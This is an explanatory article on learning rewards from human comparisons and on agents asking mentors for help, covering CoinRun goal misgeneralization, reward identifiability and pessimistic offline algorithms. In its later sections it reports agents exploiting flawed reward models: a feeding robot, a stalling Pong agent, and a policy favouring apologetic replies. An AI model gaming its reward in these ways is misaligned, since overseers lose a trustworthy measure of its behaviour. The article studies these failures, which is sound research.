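# Learning from recorded human comparisons and asking humans for help during deployment

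## Two ways human feedback reaches an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behaviour to earn more. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule for calculating the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is hard to find a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to give high values for well-scrambled eggs and low values for everything else, but most people can recognise the result they want. Human feedback uses this ability to guide the agent.

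People can give an agent feedback in two ways. They can compare examples of behaviour, usually two at a time, and a learning algorithm turns their judgements into a reward for the agent to maximise. These comparisons shape what the agent tends to do in general. People can also answer when the deployed agent asks for help with its task, which can change what it does next.

### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat learning to control a room's temperature. The thermostat is the *agent*, the room's current temperature is the *state*, and turning the heater on or off is the *action*. The *reward function* scores states and actions, in this case giving 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from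 what it observes, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, the policy becomes sensible.

Written out, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises the expected total reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\,r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\,\big],$$

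where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, $T$ is the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The subscript π matters for what follows. The policy helps to determine which states come up at all: a thermostat that never switches the heater on in winter never encounters a warm room, and so learns nothing about what to do in one.

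When nobody can write the reward function by hand, a *reward model* takes its place. It is a learned estimate of the reward function people have in mind. One way to get it is to fit it to *comparisons*, which are people's judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

*Training* is when the agent learns its policy, and *deployment* (or test time) is when it then does its real task. Conditions in the two periods seldom match exactly. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, mention people getting in a robot's way, materials its grippers cannot handle, and mechanical wear. A difference between the situations an agent meets in training and in deployment is called a *distribution shift*. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, formalize this by drawing training and test tasks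 from different distributions. The possible states, the available actions and the reward function stay the same, but the starting states and the way the world responds to actions may differ.

### Three arrangements

People can compare old recordings, compare the agent's latest behaviour, or respond when the agent asks for help during deployment. Discussions of human feedback often conflate these three arrangements, but four questions distinguish them.

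| | Comparing recorded behaviour | Comparing fresh behaviour during training | Asking in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question? | The designers or their selection algorithm, from a fixed store of recordings | The designers or their selection algorithm, from what the current policy has just done | The agent, by choosing when to ask |
| When does the person get it? | Before deployment, perhaps long after the behaviour took place | During training, soon after the behaviour | During the real task |
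| What does the answer change? | The reward model, and through it the policy | The reward model, the policy, and so the behaviour that people see next | The agent's next action and, in some designs, its later policy |
| Can it affect the action about to be taken? | No | No | Yes, if it arrives in time |

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give a clear example of learning from recorded comparisons. Their method starts with a store of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which may come from random movement or from work on different tasks. An algorithm cuts out short segments, shows them in pairs to a person to compare, and fits a reward model to the answers. It then computes a policy from the same recordings. This is *offline* learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour and requires no new actions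 from the agent. Here a person still supplies new judgements when the algorithm asks for them, but in other offline methods the comparisons are also fixed in advance.

The method can learn behavior that no single recording shows in full. In one experiment, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points on a five-by-three grid. A person preferred segments that went counter-clockwise, and the resulting policy circled the whole grid indefinitely, although no recording contained a complete circuit. Because the method is offline, the algorithm can only ask about segments that have already been recorded, but it can choose the pairs on which several candidate reward models disagree most. In the paper's tests, this worked better than the alternatives.

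Christiano and colleagues removed that limit. In their system, the agent acts and adjusts its policy to the current reward model while an algorithm sends pairs of clips of its behaviour to a person, and the reward model is continually refitted to all the comparisons so far. The clips last one or two seconds, and a person needs three to five seconds to judge a pair. Experiments with real people took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task, and the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. If the agent finds a trick that the reward model wrongly scores highly, the trick soon appears in the clips, and people can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback this way kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, but people have to be available while training runs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward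 Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for language models. Collecting fresh data lets the agent steer the data towards good policies, but it costs more because the data have to be produced on demand.

These two arrangements overlap in practice. According to Lambert, leading language models by 2026 go through many rounds of training. A developer who collects a new batch of comparisons between rounds works offline within each round, but each new batch reflects the model's fairly recent behaviour.

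In both arrangements, though, the person judges something that has already happened. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can ask for help before it acts. At each time step, the agent observes the state and decides whether to query a *mentor*, the human (or a system standing in for one) who answers its requests. If it queries, it sees the action the mentor would take in that state before choosing its own. The request is an *ask action*, which the agent takes instead of, or before, acting on the task. The mentor's answer is a recommended action for the current state, whereas a comparison ranks two past actions.

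In the standard theory of learning from queries, as Plaut and colleagues point out, the learner sees the answer only after it has acted. This is good enough when later success can make up for any mistake, but it doesn't help a self-driving car that needs advice to avoid a crash. An agent that sends its doubtful decisions for review afterwards is also asking for help during deployment, but the answer helps it in much the same way as a recorded comparison would, by improving its later behaviour.

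Designs also differ in what happens after the answer. Plaut and colleagues' agent stores the answer and applies it to similar states, so the share of time steps on which it asks can fall towards zero. The agent Trinh and colleagues tested just takes the action it is given. Danesh and colleagues let a "novice" agent hand control to an expert and decide later when to take it back. The novice never interacts with the expert during training, because it masters the training tasks alone.

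### Why "on-policy" does not settle the matter

The term *on-policy* makes these distinctions easy to confuse. Data are on-policy if they concern situations that the agent's current policy reaches. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the contrast between on-policy and off-policy from the contrast between offline and online. The first depends on whether the data show the current learner's behaviour or somebody else's, while the second usually depends on whether the data stay fixed or keep growing through new interaction.

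Lambert uses "on-policy" more loosely when describing the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. There, the term covers samples drawn from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and then used to train a different starting model. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, samples from an earlier policy are off-policy.

Even on the strict definition, both fresh comparisons and requests for help in deployment are on-policy. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people came from the current policy, and a deployed agent can only ask from a state its current policy has led it to. But on-policy comparisons don't give everything an ask action would, because the states an agent reaches depend on its environment as well as its policy. Zhao and colleagues make both dependencies explicit for language models, where the state is the text so far and how often a model reaches it depends on the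 policy and on the distribution of prompts that users send. Fresh comparisons reflect changes in the policy, but the prompt distribution stays as it was in training until somebody changes it.

The literature uses "distribution shift" for two different mismatches. The first is between the recorded comparisons and the policy being trained. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that a fixed set of comparisons can induce this shift, and shows how fresh batches improve *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the behaviour that a candidate policy would produce. The second mismatch is between training and deployment. Even if a policy has excellent coverage on every training task, its designers may have no feedback on a situation it encounters in its first week of use.

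Training feedback may even discourage an agent from asking questions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that when people rate single replies from a language model, the model has little incentive to ask clarifying questions, because it is rewarded for replies that look good immediately. They prefer to model the person as a second participant acting in the same environment. The person and the agent share a reward function, but at first only the person knows it. In this *assistance game*, the agent benefits from finding out what the person wants before committing to a course of action.

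### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game designed to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character dies, gets the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

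In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. To find out what it was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, so it had apparently learned to move right.

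This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Let $R$ be the reward function that gives reward for collecting the coin and $R'$ one that gives reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels the two agree, and the agent's policy is close to the best policy for both. On the test levels they differ, and the policy is close to the best one for $R'$ only. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck has a failure of capability instead. Langosco and colleagues consider the misdirected agent potentially more dangerous, since it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one merely has accidents. The reward function in CoinRun was correct all along, since it gave reward only for collecting coins.

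*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 50,000 test levels, in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because most coins lie roughly on the way. The rate at which an agent collects coins is therefore a poor sign of the goal it is pursuing, unless it is compared with a baseline of this kind.

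Suppose the designers had used human comparisons instead of the built-in reward. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so two clips that differ in whether the agent reaches the coin also differ in whether it reaches the end. A reward model that values the coin would therefore fit people's answers as well as one that values the right-hand end, however many answers they gave. Comparing new clips from the current policy would not help either, because it would still be playing levels with the coin at the end.

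Varying the training levels helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's performance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Where designers can foresee what will vary, this is probably the better remedy, and it needs no human on call, but someone has to think of moving the coin during training.

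A comparison can also show the agent which goal is meant if it concerns the new situation. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent gather images, without any reward, from 50 levels of the test kind. Their algorithm then proposed two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a single human choice between two pictures identified the intended one. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that used the average of both candidates instead of the human answer got it in 65.42%. The earlier comparisons had failed because they included no picture with the coin away from the right-hand end, not because of their format. This repair still requires retraining, so it needs a sample of the new levels and a pause before the agent has to perform.

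An agent with an ask action needs neither. It could stop in front of the misplaced coin, ask a mentor for the right move and make it, all within the current level. When Trinh and colleagues tried this, their agent collected more coins, but it often asked only after reaching the far wall. An ask action therefore helps only if something prompts the agent to use it before the mistake, a mentor who knows better is available, and the help is worth the mentor's time. What does an ask action add to the feedback an agent received in training, and under what conditions?

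## Fitting a reward function to recorded comparisons

How much an agent gains by asking for help depends on how much it has already learned from recorded comparisons. It learns by fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then computing a policy from that model. Either step can go wrong, and an error that is barely noticeable in the reward model can ruin the policy.

### From recordings to a policy

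*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which people compare fixed-length segments that have no rewards attached. Some versions also accept "no preference"; *PrefO2O* (2026) codes the three possible labels as 1, 0 and −1. The commonly used human-labelled datasets are small. Those used in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) contain 100 or 500 pairs of segments, each 100 time steps long, which experts labelled using set criteria.

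The reward model is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters ψ. It gives a number to each state and action, and the sum of these numbers over a segment σ is the segment's *return*, $R_\psi(\sigma)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two returns into the probability that a person prefers the first segment:

$$P_\psi(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{e^{R_\psi(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R_\psi(\sigma_1)}+e^{R_\psi(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_\psi(\sigma_1)-R_\psi(\sigma_2))}}.$$

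If the returns are 3 and 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Returns of 103 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Some versions first divide the returns by a "temperature", which sets how reliably people pick the better segment. With a temperature of 2, the probability falls to 0.73.

Training then adjusts ψ to make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*,

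$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=-\sum_{i}\log P_\psi(\sigma_i^{+}\succ\sigma_i^{-}),$$

where $\sigma_i^{+}$ is the segment the person preferred in pair $i$ and $\sigma_i^{-}$ is the other one. If the person chose the segment with return 3, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If they chose the one with return 1, it adds about 2.13. The correction to the difference in returns is proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite answer, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Surprising answers therefore change the model most. Nobody scores a single action at any point, so the algorithm has to work out from judgements of whole segments which states and actions made the difference.

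The fitted model then scores every step in the store, including steps in trajectories that no person has looked at, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm computes a policy from the scored recordings. A few labels can go a long way here. In one of the mazes that Shin and colleagues used, 15 comparisons were enough to score a million recorded steps and get a policy nearly as good as the true reward function would have given. (In that test a program supplied the labels, using the true reward.)

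### What the answers leave open

In the CoinRun training levels, a character that reaches the coin also reaches the right-hand end. Suppose $R_{\text{coin}}$ gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, as the game does, and $R_{\text{wall}}$ gives 10 for reaching the end wall. If one clip ends at the coin and another ends in a pit, both functions assign returns of 10 and 0. Both therefore give a probability of 0.99995 that a person will prefer the first clip, and both have the same loss. The two functions also have the same loss as each other on every other pair of clips from these levels, as does any mixture of them, such as 30% coin and 70% wall.

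A single pair of clips from a level where the coin is away from the wall can distinguish $R_{\text{coin}}$ from $R_{\text{wall}}$. Suppose one clip shows the character collecting a coin halfway along, and the other shows it running past the coin to the wall. If a person prefers the first, that answer is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under $R_{\text{coin}}$ as under $R_{\text{wall}}$. One answer is decisive only because the model assumes that people almost never choose the wrong clip when the rewards differ by 10. If each function gave a reward of 1 instead of 10, the ratio would be about 2.7, and the designers would want several such answers.

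Without such a pair, the biases of the network and the training algorithm determine which of the tied functions is learned. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that depend on simpler features or produce reward more often. In one of their experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. That agent had learned from the true reward, not from comparisons, but the same kind of tie arises when an algorithm fits a reward model.

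Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what even infinitely many comparisons would leave undetermined about a reward function. If people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and compare every possible fragment of behaviour, their answers determine the reward of every transition that can happen in the environment. If they compare only complete trajectories, the answers also leave room for *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that has the same value in all starting states. Over a complete trajectory these additions add up to a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

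In both cases, though, the reward for transitions that never happen in training can take any value. In the CoinRun training levels, for example, the agent never reaches the wall with the coin still uncollected. Skalse and colleagues point out that when training and deployment reach very different states, the learned reward in deployment depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

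Human inconsistency is useful here because it shows how much two returns differ. If a person picks one segment over another 88% of the time, the assumed formula implies that its return is higher by 2. If the person never made a mistake, the choices would show only that it is higher. Suppose three outcomes have returns of 3, 1 and 0, and the agent must choose between a certain 1 and a coin toss between 3 and 0. The toss is better, since it averages 1.5. If the middle outcome were worth 2, the certain option would be better, but a perfect judge would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons may not determine the best policy when chance affects what happens. Their more favourable result for noisy comparisons requires the errors to follow the assumed formula exactly and each pair to be compared many times, and real datasets meet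 neither condition.

Real recordings often contain at least a few examples that distinguish the intended goal from other goals it could be confused with. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a set of small grid-world tasks to study this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends up with calm water, so calm water predicts success about as well as reaching the goal does. The paper's method picks the recorded runs whose ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward function and places each in a single ranked list, so every answer also implies the results of several other comparisons.

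With the same number of comparisons, this method earned an average of 17.65 on a task with lava to avoid, against 8.70 for the standard approach. Most of the gap arose because the standard approach settled on the wrong feature more often. However, each method had only five runs, Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on one of the six tasks. Careful selection also can't find an informative pair if the store doesn't contain one, and the CoinRun training levels contain no informative pairs.

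### Accurate reward models, bad policies

Testing a reward model on comparisons it was not fitted to can be misleading, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They simulated a robot arm on three tasks and generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known reward function. They then trained one policy on the fitted reward model and another on the true reward.

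| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with fitted reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The fitted reward model therefore rewarded a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The fitted model gave this behaviour a total reward of 277 and gave the policy trained on the true reward only 124, so the fault lay in the model and not in the search for a policy. The held-out comparisons did not expose the fault because they came from similar recordings. Higher accuracy did not reliably indicate a better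 model either. When Tien and colleagues added human-like errors to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Low error in the reward model, then, does not imply low *regret*, the reward lost relative to a reference such as the best policy. The reason is that the error is an average over the recordings, while the regret depends on what the new policy does. Imagine a reward model that is exactly right except on one type of segment, which it overrates by 10 and which makes up one in 10,000 of the recordings. Its mean squared error is only 0.01. But a policy that seeks out high scores may produce that segment all the time, and then the model overrates everything the policy does by 10. In general,

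$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-r]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(d_\pi/d_\mu)^2\big]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]},$$

where $\hat r$ and $r$ are the estimated and true rewards, μ is the distribution of the recordings, and $d_\pi/d_\mu$ is how many times more often the policy produces a segment than the recordings do. In the example, the second factor is 0.1 and the first is 100, which gives exactly 10.

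*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the same two quantities: the reward model's error on its training data and a factor that amplifies this error as the policy moves away from those data. For the same reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward that the resulting policy earns rather than by the model's prediction error.

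A reward model can also have the wrong numbers and still lead to good choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that watches someone who is still learning a task and tries to infer what they want. In the simplest version, the program can assign all the reward to the person's latest action. As long as the person's average regret shrinks to zero, the action the program recommends becomes, on average, nearly as good as the best one. Yet no program can guarantee that its estimates approach the true rewards. This result concerns observed actions and not comparisons, but it shows why designers need not recover the reward function exactly.

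A correct reward function does not guarantee a good policy either. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent received the right reward throughout training and still learned to run to the right rather than to get the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can nearly maximise expected reward in training and still fail this way later, when the intended goal and the learned one require different behaviour. A policy that comes close to minimising the worst-case expected regret must avoid this failure. So designers who use one telling comparison to correct the reward model may also need to add levels with displaced coins to the recordings from which the agent learns its policy.

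### Coverage and pessimism

A simple penalty for straying from the recordings made performance even worse when Tien and colleagues tried it, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too. A more careful approach is *pessimism*, which judges each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Suppose the recordings contain many examples of one behaviour, with an estimated return of 5 and a plausible range from 4 to 6. Another behaviour appears only once, with an estimate of 7 and a range from 0 to 14. An algorithm that goes by the estimates chooses the second behaviour, but a pessimistic one chooses the first because its lowest plausible return is 4 rather than 0.

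Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. It first finds the reward function that makes the human answers most probable. Next it collects every candidate that explains the answers almost as well, which gives a set $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$. Finally it chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set:

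$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

Here $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution of trajectories, normally that of the recordings. The algorithm has to subtract a baseline because comparisons only give information about differences in return between trajectories. Adding 100 to every trajectory's return would fit the recorded answers equally well.

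Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result falls short of any target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ by at most

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}};r^{*})-J(\hat\pi;r^{*})\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^{2}\,\kappa^{2}\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward function, $N$ the number of comparisons, $c$ a constant and $\mathcal{N}$ a measure of how many distinct reward functions the algorithm considers. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The theorem assumes that the recorded pairs are independent samples from fixed distributions, that people's choices depend on the difference in returns through a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, that returns have a known upper limit, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also assumes that the algorithm knows how the environment responds to actions. A second version estimates this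 from the recordings, at the price of an extra term.

The factor $C_r$ measures coverage. It is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}[e_r^{2}]}}\right\},$$

where $e_r$ is the true difference in return between two trajectories minus the difference according to a candidate $r$. In the numerator, the first trajectory comes from the target policy and the second from the reference distribution, so the average is the candidate's error on the behaviour that the designers want. In the denominator, the two trajectories are a recorded pair.

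In CoinRun, suppose the target policy collects displaced coins and the candidate is $R_{\text{wall}}$. The numerator is 10, and the denominator is zero because $R_{\text{wall}}$ gets every recorded comparison right. $C_r$ and the bound are therefore infinite, however many comparisons people make. At the other extreme, $C_r$ is zero when the target policy behaves just like the reference. If the assumptions hold, the algorithm will therefore very probably do at least as well as the behaviour in the recordings.

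The factor κ reflects how little people's answers reveal when a choice is easy. If one trajectory is obviously better, everybody picks it, so the answers don't show how much better it is. For the Bradley–Terry model, κ equals $e^{r_{\max}}+2+e^{-r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. This is about 22 when $r_{\max}$ is 3 and more than 22,000 when $r_{\max}$ is 10, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of κ.

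It also matters whether the recordings cover single steps or whole trajectories. If each step of the target behaviour is half as common in the recordings as it should be, a complete 20-step trajectory may be about a million times too rare. Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is not enough in their setting, even if every reward belongs to a single step. Suppose an agent can go left or right at each of two steps, and its first choice does not affect the situation at the second. The recordings show only left-then-right and right-then-left, so each choice appears in half of them at each step. Every recording has a return of 1, whether going left earns 1 and going right earns 0 or the rewards are the other way round. People therefore choose between the recordings at random in both cases, and no number of their answers can show whether to go left twice or right twice.

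Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this problem by assuming that both trajectories in each pair come from one policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. Such a policy could not keep alternating as in the example. If it went left half the time, a quarter of the recordings would go left twice, and comparing these with the others would show which direction was better. Their pessimistic algorithm produces a policy $\bar\pi$ that falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by roughly

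$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\bar\pi)\;\lesssim\;H^{2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^{*})}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the comparison model. Here $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $C_{sa}$ is the largest factor by which the best policy uses any state and action more often than the recordings do. A task twice as long therefore needs up to 16 times as many comparisons.

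Ren and Xie also assume Bradley–Terry choices, a true reward function among the candidates, and a class of value functions rich enough to represent expected future reward for each candidate. They prove that the $H^2$ is unavoidable when each trajectory comes with a noisy numerical score, but they don't prove this for comparisons. Some objectives require much more data. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, and the data record only the overall outcome, learning may take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, or about a billion for 30 steps.

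Both guarantees assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. This assumption is easy to violate, and it fails when the reward model cannot represent what people care about. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the robot's sensors, while the preferences still depended on it. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the food was visible.

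### Choosing pairs and testing the method

Since labels are scarce, it can help to ask about informative pairs. Shin and colleagues measure how much their candidate reward models disagree about a pair as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that predict a preference for the first segment. This value is highest when the models split evenly. On a scale where 100 is the performance with the true reward, asking about the pairs with the most disagreement scored 93.5 on a small maze and 86.4 on a larger one, compared with 78.2 and 71.6 for randomly chosen pairs. On a traffic-merging task, however, random pairs scored higher, at 110.1 against 89.0.

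One drawback is that the reward models may disagree about behaviour that no good policy would ever produce. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore look for disagreement about value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect. For each pair of trajectories, they compute

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1))-(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are value estimates that come from two different reward models, and they ask about the pair with the largest result. They also add a practical form of pessimism. Where the value estimates vary widely, the algorithm gives less weight to future reward, so that an uncertain promise of later gains has less influence on the policy. With these changes, ten comparisons per task gave good results on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

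In 2023, Shin and colleagues found that many datasets used to test offline reinforcement learning are poorly suited to testing learned rewards. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection, and replaced all the rewards with zero or with a constant. Performance often barely changed. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a policy trained with the true reward scored 1,046 and one trained with a constant reward scored 1,127, while a random policy scored 18. Many offline algorithms largely imitate the recordings, so they don't need to know the reward if the recorded behaviour is already good. For their main tests, they kept only five of the 17 datasets. The reward mattered most in the mazes, where the recordings show movement to many places and only the reward indicates which one is the goal.

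Researchers have since moved towards tasks such as Meta-World, but they still use the older datasets. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, includes D4RL walking and hopping tasks. It uses human labels for only one dataset, a version of the hopping recordings on which Shin and colleagues' constant reward did well. It computes the labels for the other datasets from the true reward. A high score on a dataset where a constant reward does well is weak evidence that a method has learned what people want.

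Other recent methods drop the separate reward model. Yang, Hsu and colleagues first train a network on unlabelled recordings to predict which states different policies will visit, then use the comparisons to pick the policy that best fits people's preferences. They did this partly because reward models fitted to few labels gave middling scores to both good and bad behaviour. In their tests, the method matched or beat the alternatives with far fewer labels, though it still learns only from what the recordings contain.

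Despite these limits, recorded comparisons have practical advantages that are hard to get otherwise. The agent never has to try a dangerous movement so that a person can reject it. People can give their answers at any time before deployment, and nobody has to be on call afterwards. The recordings can also be reused. Shin and colleagues used the same random journeys that produced the counter-clockwise circuit to teach an agent to circle clockwise, stay near the top, or trace a Z, changing only the preferences. Six volunteers also managed to teach the original circuit. In another experiment, the recordings showed a cart moving at random with a pole hinged to it, and the pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 time steps out of 200. After learning from comparisons of those recordings, the agent balanced it for 111.

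## Collecting comparisons on the agent's own behaviour during training

Recorded comparisons tend to cover a policy's behaviour less well as the policy improves, because it usually improves on the recorded behaviour by doing something different. People can fill the gap by comparing examples of the new behaviour, but they have to keep doing so because each correction changes the policy's behaviour again.

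### The loop

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a system in which the policy acts, people compare clips of its latest behaviour, the reward model learns from their answers, and the policy adjusts to the reward model's scores. These steps run in parallel throughout training.

The timing of the labels matters. On simulated robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came at the start, from a randomly initialised policy. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate was $2\times10^6/(T+2\times10^6)$ of its initial value, so it fell by half after two million frames and by nine-tenths after 18 million. The early labels give the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones cover states it reaches only after some training. On Atari games, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old answers would not outweigh new ones.

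Human labellers can't follow such a schedule exactly. In the Atari games, human labels often worked only about as well as a set 40% smaller that a program computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the causes were human error, disagreements between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace, which can concentrate labels in narrow parts of a game. Labour was still cheap. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

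The reward model also includes a 10% chance that the person responds at random, to account for careless answers. In the earlier CoinRun example, one answer about a displaced coin was 22,000 times as probable under $R_{\text{coin}}$ as under $R_{\text{wall}}$. This assumption lowers the ratio to about 19, so a single mistaken answer distorts the learned reward much less.

### What went wrong without fresh comparisons

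Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to find out which mattered. One version used only comparisons collected at the beginning of training. The robotics tests used 700 labels and five runs per task. The tests on seven Atari games used three runs and 5,500 labels, or 5,000 in the version with only early comparisons. A program generated all the labels from the true reward, so they contained no human error.

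The version without fresh comparisons did poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Clips from an untrained player probably show many lost points and very few won ones, which would explain why the reward model learned to penalise losing points but not to reward winning them.

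Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the early clips came from an untrained policy and were an unusually poor set of recordings. Shin and colleagues' maze results show that a fixed set of recordings can work well when it includes movement to many different places. Fresh comparisons matter most when good behaviour looks very different from anything in the recordings.

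### Over-optimisation

A reward model that is accurate at first can still fail if nobody updates it while the policy keeps optimising against it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper, describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. A policy can exploit a quirk like this by producing such replies far more often than they appeared in the original data. The reward model's score then keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls, which is called *over-optimisation*.

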